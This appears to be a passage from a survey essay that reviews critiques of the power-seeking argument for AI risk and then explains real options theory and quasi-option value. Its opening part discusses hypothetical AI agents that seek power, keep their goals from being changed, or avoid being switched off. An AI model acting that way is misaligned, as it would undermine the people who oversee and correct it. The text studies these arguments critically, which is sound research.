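Gallow's formal results are about counting goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown to us. To represent our ignorance, he assigns every way the world might turn out a random number for how much the agent would like it. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

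Proposition 3 is that, in any one-off choice between acts A and B, such an agent is just as likely to prefer A as to prefer B. This is because every set of desires the agent might have can be reversed, so that whatever it liked more than average it likes less than average by the same amount. The reversed desires are exactly as likely as the originals, and they rank the two acts the other way round. So if the agent can either seize a power station or knit a scarf, we have no reason to expect one more than the other.

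No act in a one-off choice therefore has more than an even chance of being the agent's favourite, because it has to beat every alternative. But with three or more acts, some can be more likely to be the favourite than others. Proposition 4 is that if an agent's desires come from a normal distribution (the bell curve), the agent is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance.

The reason is that expected utility is an average over an act's possible results. Averages of several random numbers tend to fall near the middle, while a single random number is more often very high or very low. An act with one certain result is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Formally, the spread of our guesses about an act's expected utility is proportional to

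‖P‖ = √(Σ P(*W*)²)

where P(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to world *W*. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results. If the agent can choose one act of the certain kind or either of two coin flips, it will choose the certain act about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32% of the time.

The bias is small, and Gallow doubts that it favours the things on Bostrom's list. He sees no general reason why acquiring resources should leave less to chance than other acts. Improving one's own mind may leave more to chance, because the agent can't easily predict what its cleverer self will choose. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person who is asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

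Proposition 4 relies on an assumption that Turner and colleagues don't make. Their robot cares only about the states it visits. Gallow allows the agent to care about how it reached a result as well as about the result itself, so two different acts never lead to exactly the same world. He calls this a "grand world" decision. He justifies it on the grounds that we are trying to predict real agents, and a real agent might prefer not to interrupt its calculations of π to seize resources, even if seizing them would let it calculate more digits.

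Proposition 3 holds with or without this assumption, and it doesn't contradict the theorems of Turner and colleagues or Tarsney. Those theorems concern positions from which the agent can still choose, and such a position is worth as much as the best option available there. If the agent's desires are reversed, that option becomes the worst, and the agent will choose a different one. This is why Gallow gets a different result when an agent makes several choices in a row.

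### More choices without more safety

Philosophers disagree about how rational agents handle a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later do better by abandoning the plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes those predictions as given when choosing now.

The difference between resolute and sophisticated agents can matter a great deal. In one of Gallow's examples, a perfect predictor has given an agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back, and nothing otherwise. Before deciding whether to hand one back, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A resolute agent learns the prediction, hands one paperclip back and is left with 99. A sophisticated agent knows that once it has learned the prediction, it will see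 no point in handing one back, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it chooses acts based on what they are evidence for, it gives up the 90 to stay ignorant, hands one back and keeps 9. It accepts this loss to avoid free information because it can't trust its later self to follow the best plan.

The two kinds of agent behave more alike in a game Gallow calls Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, and an agent that reaches the last day must take the last one. A resolute agent with random desires has ten plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with waiting, so the agent waits on the first day with 90% probability.

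A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the one its later self would take, the best of the other nine. It takes the first prize only if it prefers it to all the others, so it also waits with 90% probability. Gallow expects both kinds of agent to lean towards acts that allow more choices later, although the effect's size may differ between them in other games.

Similar reasoning leads Gallow to accept one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b* but could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose *a*. It gets the better of two results if it keeps its desires, but only a single result if it changes them. When the values of all three results are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

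None of this makes the agent likely to protect its life. In another game, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing allows more choices later, so Gallow concludes that either kind of agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option, and that a resolute agent is especially likely to.

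Suppose the game has at most ten rounds and a resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan. It can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all, which makes eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. The agent's overall chance of dying is about 53%. It is biased towards acts that might lead to more choices, but those acts may kill it before it can make them.

This example depends on letting the agent care about how it survived. If it cared only about whether it survived, half of all agents would take the safe option immediately and the other half would keep playing in the hope of dying. The example also depends on the safe option ending the game, whereas staying alive usually leaves an agent with plenty of further choices. A defender of the power-seeking argument can therefore say that roulette is an unusual case. Gallow's broader point still holds, because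 we need to know what decision an agent faces before we can say whether keeping options open will make it protect itself.

The same is true of threats to humanity. Humans might switch an AI system off, which would leave it with fewer choices, but it might also face fewer decisions in a world without other agents. Gallow concludes that the biases he found "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

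### Dreamland and swapped goals

Because Turner and colleagues count shuffled reward functions, their conclusions depend on how many states a model contains. Thorstad exploits this in a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

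If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Suppose we add Dreamland to the hallway with two rooms, where a very patient robot with random rewards chose shutdown for about 24% of goals. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot can stay in any of them, entering it is the best choice for about 76% of goals. With a hundred states, this rises to about 97%.

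Thorstad thinks supporters have two possible answers, both unattractive. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this more plausible, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, so we can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is only one state among many.

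This is a serious problem for results that depend on swapping rewards between states. It doesn't affect Tarsney's results about cases where one position offers everything another offers, because their proofs never swap outcomes. But to apply those results to survival, he has to treat doing nothing as equivalent to being dead, and a grand world agent might care about the difference.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also questions whether swapped goals are evidence about an actual agent, which pursues the goals it has. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Half of the ways to assign those two values favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three-quarters of the ways to assign the four values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

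The natural reply is that we could easily have built agents with the swapped goals by mistake. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that training with different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. In Krakovna and Kramar's more precise version of this idea, the original and swapped goals fit the training record equally well. Thorstad responds that neither he nor a capable AI system learns values by drawing them at random. His parents and upbringing made it very unlikely that he would value robbery, and reasonable training, even if far from perfect, could do the same for an AI system.

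Supporters therefore need to show that training is likely to produce dangerous goals, not just that it could. Thorstad concludes, drawing on Gallow, that we can't reach strong conclusions about AI behaviour from almost no assumptions about AI systems. We need to know about their design, their ability to learn values and the environments in which they train. He thinks governments should expect an argument as strong as their concern, which had by then led to an international summit in Britain in 2023 and a bill passed by California's legislature in 2024. He adds that weaker evidence of AI risk would strengthen the case for spending on problems such as poverty and global health instead.

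Showing that an argument fails doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Tarsney describes Gallow's and Thorstad's objections as mainly negative, since neither offers a comprehensive case that AI systems will not seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for signs of power-seeking in a language model's answers, concludes that the critics have changed what supporters of the argument need to show with evidence but have not removed the safety concern.

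### Turner's second thoughts

Turner is now one of the sharper critics of his own early work. Another researcher had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and require infinite computation. Turner replied that optimal agents were a sensible simplification to start from. He later wrote that the other researcher had been right and that ignoring the advice was a serious error.

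He also came to think that the 2019 paper made a mistake in treating rewards as goals. In reinforcement learning, the reward controls how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the system after an action. The trained system may pursue something other than reward, or may not plan around goals at all. So the best policy for a reward function needn't resemble the policy a system learns when trained with that reward.

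Turner's third doubt is close to Thorstad's. He now rejects the inference that training will probably produce a certain kind of system because most possible systems are of that kind. One example he cites is a neural network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those problems right gets nearly all the others wrong, but in practice networks do learn to add. Training strongly favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This also weakens Krakovna and Kramar's result, which treats a goal and its swapped version as equally likely.

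Turner has called both of his power-seeking papers irrelevant counting arguments, but he still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan using internal goals, even if not about optimal policies for a reward function. He prefers the later paper, written with Tadepalli, because it covers learned and imperfect decision-making, and he thinks it has a real chance of applying to realistic agents.

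None of these doubts is about the resources an agent needs to keep its options open. Turner still worries about AI, but he is less worried that ordinary training will accidentally produce a system that schemes for power, and more worried that people will deliberately turn AI systems into agents and tell them to carry out large projects.

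## What waiting is worth to an investor

Real options theory treats business opportunities as options and puts a price on keeping them open. A firm that can postpone an investment has a valuable option, which it gives up by investing. Its managers should therefore estimate the option's monetary value and count it as a cost of investing. If the option is worth little, or waiting is expensive, the firm should invest at once.

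Business schools had long taught the simpler rule of investing whenever a project's net present value is positive. Net present value is the money a project will bring in minus the money it will cost, with future sums scaled down for the interest the firm could have earned in the meantime. Pindyck (2005) explains in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* that this rule compares investing today with never investing, although most firms could also invest later.

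The newer theory began with a puzzle about debt. In *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), the finance economist Stewart Myers described many corporate assets, particularly opportunities to grow, as call options, which he named "real options". Their value depends on what the firm later decides to do, and debt can distort that decision. Suppose a firm with no other assets owes its lenders $50 and can spend $40 of its shareholders' money on a project worth $60. The project would create $20 of value, but the lenders would take the first $50. The shareholders would get only $10 for their $40, so they would let the option lapse.

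McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when a firm should use such an option. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought this work together and applied it to whole industries and to government policy.

### A factory that can wait a year

Dixit and Pindyck's introductory example is the widget factory from Pindyck's earlier paper with the dollar amounts doubled. The factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $200 now and for either $300 or $100 from next year on. The odds are still even and the interest rate is still 10%.

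| Plan | Value today if the price rises | Value today if the price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $1,600 | −$400 | $600 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | $1,545 | $0 | $773 |

Building now has a positive net present value, but waiting is worth $173 more. The same conclusion follows from adding the $773 opportunity, which the firm gives up by building, to the $1,600 construction cost. The total of $2,373 is more than the finished factory's $2,200 value.

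A firm that waits loses this year's $200 of revenue but saves about $145 by paying for the factory a year later. It also avoids a 50% chance of owning a factory worth $500 less than it cost, and avoiding that risk is worth $227 today. Environmental economists call this $227 quasi-option value. The Texas A&M lecture notes *DP Examples and Option Value* (2024) separate it from the effect of postponement alone, which here is a loss of about $55.

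The gain from waiting doesn't depend on how far the price might rise, because if it rises the firm ends up with a factory whether or not it waited. If the price could rise to $400 instead of $300, building now would be worth $1,100 and waiting $1,273, so the difference would still be $173. How far the price might fall matters much more. If it could fall only to $140, building now would be worth $800 and the firm shouldn't wait.

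Waiting can be right even when a price fall is unlikely. With an 80% chance of a price rise, building now is worth $1,200 and waiting is worth $1,236. The firm should build at once only if the chance of a rise is above 88%. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, it should build at once if the factory costs less than about $1,283, because the revenue lost by waiting outweighs the protection against a fall.

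None of this requires the firm to dislike risk. If investors can trade widgets, they can work out the $773 without knowing anyone's attitude to risk. An investor could buy the opportunity to build and also sell 8.5 borrowed widgets, to be replaced next year. If the price rises, the opportunity is worth $1,700 and replacing the widgets costs $2,550. If the price falls, the opportunity is worthless and replacing the widgets costs $850. The investor owes a net $850 either way, so the combination carries no risk and should earn 10%, the same as a safe loan. Borrowing the widgets costs a fee of 10% of their price, and with that fee included, the combination earns 10% only if the opportunity costs $773.

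Many projects have no close counterpart that investors can trade. The firm can still compare its plans as in the table, but it has to choose a discount rate. Pindyck notes that in this case there is no theory for determining the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about what investors or managers want.

### When the uncertainty never ends

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. In McDonald and Siegel's model it never does. The value of the finished project, *V*, rises or falls at every moment by a random percentage that doesn't depend on earlier changes. In the simplest version, the firm can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time to get the project, and the opportunity never expires. It should invest as soon as *V* reaches

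*V\** = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1)

where

*b* = 1/2 − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2*r*/σ²}

Here *r* is the interest rate on a safe loan. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the project's yearly percentage changes in value. The yield forgone by waiting, δ, is the income the finished project would pay each year as a share of its value. For a block of flats, it is the net rent that someone misses by owning only the right to build them.

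The number *b* measures how heavily the firm should discount a profit that it will collect only when *V* has risen far enough. A dollar due when *V* first reaches *V\** is worth (*V*/*V\**)ᵇ dollars today. The firm therefore chooses the target *V\** that makes

(*V*/*V\**)ᵇ × (*V\** − *I*)

as large as possible. A higher target means a larger profit, but the firm will probably wait longer for it and may never get it. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, pointed out that a shopkeeper setting a price faces almost the same problem, since a higher price brings more profit per sale and fewer sales. If a 1% price rise loses *b*% of sales, the best price is the shopkeeper's cost times *b*/(*b* − 1).

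With an interest rate and a forgone yield of 4% each and volatility of 20%, *b* is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Suppose the project costs $100 and is worth $100 today. Investing now would earn nothing. Planning to invest when the project's value reaches $150 is worth about $22 today, which is the $50 profit discounted by a factor of (100/150)². Planning to invest at $200 is worth $25, and at $300 about $22.

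If volatility rises to 30%, the threshold rises to about 2.76 times the cost and the opportunity is worth about $36. More uncertainty therefore makes a firm's opportunities more valuable but makes the firm less willing to invest in them. Pindyck suggests this is why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land with oil under it but spent less on developing it.

A higher cost of delay has the opposite effect. In the table below, the interest rate stays at 4% and volatility at 20%, and only the yield forgone by waiting changes.

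| Yield forgone by waiting | *b* | Invest when the project is worth | Value of the opportunity when a $100 project is worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.41 | 3.41 times its cost | $43 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 times its cost | $25 |
| 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 times its cost | $12 |
| 20% | 9.22 | 1.12 times its cost | $4 |

If the forgone yield were zero, the firm would never invest, because holding the opportunity would earn everything the project could and the firm would also keep its $100. As the yield grows, the threshold approaches the plain net present value rule. An agent that loses a fifth of a project's value each year it waits should hardly wait at all, however uncertain the future is.

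Even when the best policy is to wait until a project is worth double its cost, investing somewhat earlier may be almost as good. At a 4% yield, if a project costs $100 and is now worth $110, investing earns the firm $10, while the opportunity to invest later is worth about $30. When the project is worth $150, investing earns $50 and the opportunity is worth about $56. At $190, the figures are $90 and $90.25, so the firm would give up only 25 cents by investing immediately.

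### Rivals who won't wait

The analysis so far assumes that nobody else can take the opportunity. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of models with competitors, describes two simple ways to add rivals. If the firm can anticipate their arrival, they have the same effect as a higher yield forgone by waiting, as in the lower rows of the table. If they arrive at random, the firm faces a constant risk of a sudden loss.

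Suppose a rival's arrival would destroy the opportunity but wouldn't harm a project the firm had already built. If rivals arrive once every 12.5 years on average, the threshold in the 4% example falls from 2.0 times the cost to 1.5 times. If they arrive once every five years, it falls to about 1.33 times.

These rivals don't choose when to arrive, whereas real competitors are also deciding when to invest. Economists have modelled an industry in which *n* identical firms sell the same product and gradually add capacity, each taking the others' plans as given. If a 1% higher price reduces demand by γ%, firms invest when new capacity is worth *n*γ/(*n*γ − 1) times its cost. For γ = 1.5, a monopolist waits until new capacity is worth three times its cost. The multiple falls to 1.5 with two firms, about 1.15 with five and about 1.07 with ten. Ten firms therefore invest close to the point where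 the plain rule would have them invest, and if firms also build early to deter one another, even the remaining 7% gap may disappear.

Competitive firms still wait for prices to rise well above their costs. Pindyck describes work by the economist John Leahy, who found that firms in an industry with many small competitors enter at the same price whether they take later entrants into account or ignore them. With the numbers from the 4% example, that price is twice the price that would cover a firm's costs if it lasted forever. But new entrants will stop the price from rising further, while nothing stops it from falling, so a factory built at that price is worth only what it cost. Competition removes the profit from waiting but not the delay, so we can't infer that an option is valuable just because firms are slow to act.

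Competition can even make firms slower to invest. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can each start a research project with uncertain returns. In one equilibrium, competition reduces the value of waiting and one firm invests before the other. In another, both wait longer than a single firm would, because each fears that starting will set off a race for the patent. Firms can also wait in the hope of learning from one another's experiments, and Pindyck warns that if they all do this, nobody invests.

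### Options that come from acting

Waiting keeps one option open but can prevent a firm from getting others. A pharmaceutical company has to research a compound before it can test it, and test it before it can sell it, so by paying for each stage it gets the option to go on to the next. A firm that wants as many options as possible may therefore have to spend money early and irreversibly.

Early spending makes most sense when it is the only way to learn. Pindyck adapts his example of the smaller widget factory, where the price is $100 now and will be either $150 or $50 from next year. In this version, the firm can build the factory only this year, for $1,200, so it can't wait to see the price. Building without knowing next year's price would lose $100 on average. But if $50 of market research would reveal that price, the firm should pay for the research and build only if the price will rise.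 This plan is worth $150 on average after subtracting the cost of the research. A firm following the plain rule would be too cautious here, because it would reject the project without paying for the research.

Early investment can also change what rivals do. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998), in *Strategic Growth Options*, studied firms whose first investment helps them exploit later growth, either by discouraging rivals from entering or by leading rivals to give up more of the market. When this advantage is large, more uncertainty encourages investment.

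In a market where production is free and the price is θ minus the quantity sold, a firm alone earns θ²/4, while each of two competing firms earns θ²/9. If θ is 10, a firm that keeps its rival out earns about $14 more than one that shares the market. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 20, its average is still 10, but keeping the rival out is worth about $28 on average. An early investor gains a great deal if the market turns out to be large and loses at most its investment if the market is empty.

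But more uncertainty also raises the value of waiting, so its overall effect depends on how much an early start helps. In *Strategic Growth Options in Network Industries*, Lin and Kulatilaka (2007) expect an early start to help a lot in markets where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, since an early commitment can convince potential users that a standard will succeed. They find that when uncertainty is high, the benefit of investing early often outweighs the value of waiting and lowers the threshold for investment.

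The advice to keep options open is therefore ambiguous when acting now and waiting each preserve options that the other would lose. The agent has to estimate what each set of options is worth, and counting the options won't help.

### Paying to keep a closed mine

Keeping an option open can also cost money. Pindyck describes a copper mine model by the economists Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz. An idle mine can flood or cave in, so the owner has to pay for upkeep to be able to reopen it, and reopening it costs extra. An owner who abandons the mine permanently has to pay to restore the land but no longer pays for upkeep.

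Suppose the copper price has a 20% chance of recovering next year. If it does, the mine will be worth $100 million after reopening costs, and if it doesn't, the mine will never be worth reopening. At 10% interest, the option to reopen is worth about $18 million today. If a year's upkeep costs $20 million, the owner should let the mine flood (ignoring the cost of restoring the land), even though the option is useful.

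Abandoning a project is also irreversible, so a firm should be slow to do it. McDonald and Siegel applied the same analysis to abandoning a project as to investing in one. Suppose a project's income varies unpredictably while its upkeep is fixed, again with 4% interest, a 4% yield and 20% volatility. A manager using the plain rule would close the project as soon as income fell below upkeep. But income might recover, so the manager should keep the project open until income has fallen to half of upkeep.

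The owner of a mine should leave it as it is, open or closed, when the copper price is between the price that justifies closing it and the higher price that justifies opening it. Two identical mines can therefore be in different states at the same copper price, one open and one closed, with both owners acting sensibly. Pindyck thinks this helps explain why many copper mines that opened when prices were high in the 1970s stayed open in the mid-1980s, when inflation-adjusted prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression.

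### When waiting is worth nothing

According to Pindyck, the plain net present value rule is correct when the firm can fully undo the investment, when the future income is certain, or when the firm must invest now or never.

Investing now can be better than waiting even if the firm would lose some money by undoing the investment. In Dixit and Pindyck's example, if the firm could sell the factory next year should the widget price fall, it should build immediately as long as it could get back more than about $1,480 of its $1,600. With a full refund, building now would be worth $827, compared with $773 for waiting. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows more generally that the ability to sell later raises the incentive to invest now, while the ability to expand later reduces it.

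Removing uncertainty isn't always enough to make the plain rule valid. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, an earlier version of their article, wrote that the rule is valid only if the project's value has no variance or is expected to shrink infinitely fast. But if the interest rate is 4%, the yield forgone is 2% and nothing is uncertain, the firm should still wait until the project is worth twice its cost, because until then it earns more interest on its unspent money than the project would pay. This gain from waiting is not option value, since the firm could fix the investment date today and lose nothing.

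As with the racehorse tip, news is worth nothing if it couldn't change the decision. If the price of a widget could fall no lower than $150, the factory would still be worth $1,650 after bad news, so the firm would build it for $1,600 either way. Waiting would cost the firm about $55.

Finally, if the firm has to decide today, for example because a mining lease is about to expire, it has no later choice to preserve. If the widget factory were a now-or-never choice, building it would be worth $600 and not building it would be worth nothing, so the firm should build, even with a 50% chance of regretting it.

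## Irreversible development and the value of learning first

Environmental economists usually study a government deciding whether to build on wild land, rather than a firm deciding whether to build a factory. If the government leaves the land alone, it can still build later, but if it builds, it may never be able to restore what was there.

Environmental economists developed their theory separately from the investment theorists. Its central idea is quasi-option value, the gain from learning more before making an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) published a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*.

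### A dam in Hells Canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, is the deepest gorge in North America. In the 1960s, rival groups wanted to build another large hydroelectric dam there. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the licensing commission in 1967 and told it to consider whether any dam would be in the public interest. The economist John Krutilla gave evidence at the new hearings.

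Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti published the underlying calculation in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972). A dam's benefit is the money it saves over the cheapest alternative source of power. Those alternatives get cheaper as better power stations replace old ones, so the dam saves less each year. Allowing for this cut the dam's net present value by about half. Meanwhile, demand to visit wild canyons rises as the population grows and gets richer, but the supply of canyons is fixed.

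At a discount rate of 9%, the dam was worth $13.8 million. Fisher and colleagues assumed that demand for visits would at first grow by 10% a year, that the canyon would be full after 20 years and that the value of a visit would rise by 5% a year. Preserving the canyon would then be worth as much as the dam if its first-year benefits were $80,122. They estimated those benefits at $895,000, almost half from 84,000 days of fishing at $5 a day and the rest from hunting.

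A conventional analysis would have compared this $895,000 with the dam's average benefit of $2.9 million a year and favoured the dam. Preservation is worth more than the dam only because its benefits grow. If they stayed at $895,000 a year forever, they would be worth about $9.9 million today, less than the dam. The $5 a day was also assumed, not estimated from a study of what visitors would pay. But even if the $895,000 were six times too high, preservation would still be worth more under every combination of growth and discount rates in the paper's main table.

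More generally, they showed that a government should sometimes refuse a project whose current benefits exceed its costs, if it would soon want to undo the project and couldn't. The case for the dam in Hells Canyon was getting weaker every year, so the choice was to build it immediately or never, and they recommended against building it.

This calculation leaves out learning. Fisher and colleagues mentioned that a government could spare the canyon and later change its mind, for instance if energy costs rose, but they put no value on that option.

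### Putting a number on learning

Suppose a government can develop a site now or leave it alone for now. Developing it now yields *b* immediately and 10 later. Leaving it alone yields nothing now. Later, the untouched site will have a 40% chance of being worth 30 and will otherwise be worth nothing. The government could still develop it then, which would yield 10.

| Choice now | What the government does later | Expected total |
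|---|---|---|
| Develop | Nothing, as it has no choice left | *b* + 10 |
| Preserve, without learning the site's value | Keeps the site | 12 |
| Preserve, and learn the site's value | Keeps the site if it is worth 30, otherwise develops it | 18 |

A government that expects to learn nothing should preserve the site only if *b* is below 2. One that expects to learn the site's value should preserve it if *b* is below 8. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value. If *K* is the later value of keeping the site and *D* is the later value of developing it,

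quasi-option value = E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. This is Good's theorem about free information, applied to a government that has already decided to preserve the site for now, so the quasi-option value can never be negative.

We can also think of it as a tax. A planner who ignores learning and compares *b* + 10 with 12 will decide correctly if charged 6 for developing now. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

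Developing the site immediately can be right even when quasi-option value is positive. If *b* is 9, the government should develop now, even though it would gain 6 from learning if it waited. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) say that another economist disputed Arrow and Fisher's result because he confused the gain from learning with the overall advantage of preserving, which can be negative. They also warn that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit like recreation, so an analyst who has already allowed for what the government will learn would count it twice by adding it.

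The case for preservation can be strong even when the quasi-option value is small. If the site had a 90% chance of being worth 30, the government should preserve it for any *b* below 18. But the quasi-option value would be only 1, because the government would very probably still keep the site after learning its value.

### Other things called option value

The economist Burton Weisbrod used the term "option value" in 1964 for something closer to insurance. Suppose a visit to a canyon next year is worth $100 to you, but there is a 10% chance that a dam will flood the canyon first. Removing that risk is worth $10 on average, but if you dislike risk you might pay $12. Weisbrod's option value is the extra $2. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains that this option value comes from risk aversion, whereas quasi-option value exists even for an agent that doesn't mind risk.

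The economist Anthony Fisher, who had worked on both Hells Canyon and quasi-option value, argued that quasi-option value was equivalent to the investor's value of waiting. Mensink and Requate (2005) replied in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that his proof was flawed. They showed that the investor's value combines quasi-option value with the value of postponement alone, as in the widget factory example. The value of postponement alone does not depend on uncertainty and can be negative.

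*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning if the government preserves the site. It describes the investor's measure as the net value of preserving the site when the government will learn. We can see the difference by varying *b*.

| *b* | Develop now | Preserve and learn | Quasi-option value | Investor's value of waiting | Better choice |
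|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 6 | 6 | Preserve |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 6 | 3 | Preserve |
| 7 | 17 | 18 | 6 | 1 | Preserve |
| 9 | 19 | 18 | 6 | 0 | Develop |

The investor's measure compares waiting with the government's best choice if it had to decide now or never. It falls as developing now becomes more attractive, but never below zero, because the government doesn't have to wait. In this example it is also the most that the government should pay for research into the site's value. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) similarly distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

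Quasi-option value can also be too small by itself to justify waiting. Suppose the site has a 20% chance of being worth 30. Without news, the government would plan to develop it later for 10 rather than keep it for an average of 6, so being able to develop later is worth 4 even if the government learns nothing. Learning adds another 4. Under the rule in Traeger's working paper *What's the Option?* (2013), the government should develop now only if the advantage over never developing is greater than the sum of these two amounts. That advantage is *b* + 4, so *b* must be above 4. A planner who counted only the quasi-option value would develop at any positive *b*.

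### When learning favours building

According to OECD guidance, quasi-option value requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody will find out what the site is worth before the government's next decision, waiting is pointless. If research has a 50% chance of finishing in time, the quasi-option value in the main example falls from 6 to 3, and the government should preserve the site only if *b* is below 5.

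Sometimes the only way to learn is to build, which strengthens the case for some irreversible development. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell.

Suppose *b* is 1, benefits are proportional to area and the government can learn the site's value only by developing a tenth of it. Preserving the whole site would be worth 12 and developing all of it 11. Developing a tenth and then deciding about the rest would be worth 17.3. This remains the best plan unless the government would have to develop more than about 86% of the site to learn its value.

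Fisher and Hanemann thought cases like the oil wells were unusual in environmental policy, where the main uncertainty is often about what nature is worth. Scientists can study the medicinal uses of a plant without clearing the forest where it grows. Graham-Tomasi similarly points out that the prospect of better research on tropical forests is a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may show that they are worth less than we thought.

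### When the choice is how much to build

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results for all-or-nothing choices or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. But governments also have to decide how much forest to clear or how much carbon dioxide to allow.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) define the irreversibility effect for such choices. An agent shows the effect if expecting better information makes its choice today more flexible or leaves it equally flexible.

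In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that determines, in some cases, whether the prospect of better information should raise or lower development today. It concerns how the effect of one more unit of development today on the agent's best expected payoff later depends on what the agent will then believe. Better information makes those future beliefs more varied. If the effect is a concave function of beliefs, more varied beliefs lower its average, so the agent should develop no more than it would without the better information. If the function is convex, the agent should develop no less. If it is neither, the theorem doesn't determine the direction.

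The example of the site meets the concave condition. If *p* is the government's later probability that the site is worth 30, developing the whole site now changes its later payoff by

10 − max(30*p*, 10)

At *p* = 0.4 this is −2. If the government will learn the truth, *p* will become either 1, where the change is −20, or 0, where it is 0, so the average change is −8. The immediate gain *b* therefore has to make up for a loss of 2 if the government won't learn the truth and 8 if it will, which are the same two thresholds as before.

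In one of Epstein's examples, expecting information can make an agent choose less flexibility. A person divides their wealth between consumption in three periods and will learn the return on an investment before making it. Saving more in the first period keeps more options open. Suppose this person has $100, earns no interest at first and can then make an investment that is equally likely to quadruple or lose three-quarters of its value. If their utility from consuming *c* dollars is −1/*c*, they should save about $71.10 in the first period if they won't learn the return before investing, but only about $70.30 if they will. Knowing the return will help them divide their savings better between the last two periods, so they can save slightly less.

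This reversal may also apply to environmental policy. Under the precautionary principle in some international treaties, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious and irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that, for utility functions like the saver's, expecting scientific progress justifies stricter precautions now if relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of risk, is below 1. If it is above 1, as it is for the saver, whose relative risk aversion is 2, expecting progress justifies looser precautions.

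In these functions, one number sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Narain and colleagues varied the two separately in simulations and found that the dislike of uneven consumption causes the reversal. They consider such cases special because most investment analysis adds up discounted benefits over time. An agent that cares mainly about its total payoff will therefore usually show the irreversibility effect, but one that needs a steady income may not.

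### Greenhouse gases and power plants

Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which seems like a good reason to emit less until we know how much harm they do. But investments in cutting emissions can also be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between emitting less, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste of money.

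Suppose a government can prevent some emissions by spending $10 million on a plant that has no other use. The emissions have a 40% chance of causing $30 million of damage and are otherwise harmless. If the government will learn nothing more, it should build the plant, because the expected damage is $12 million.

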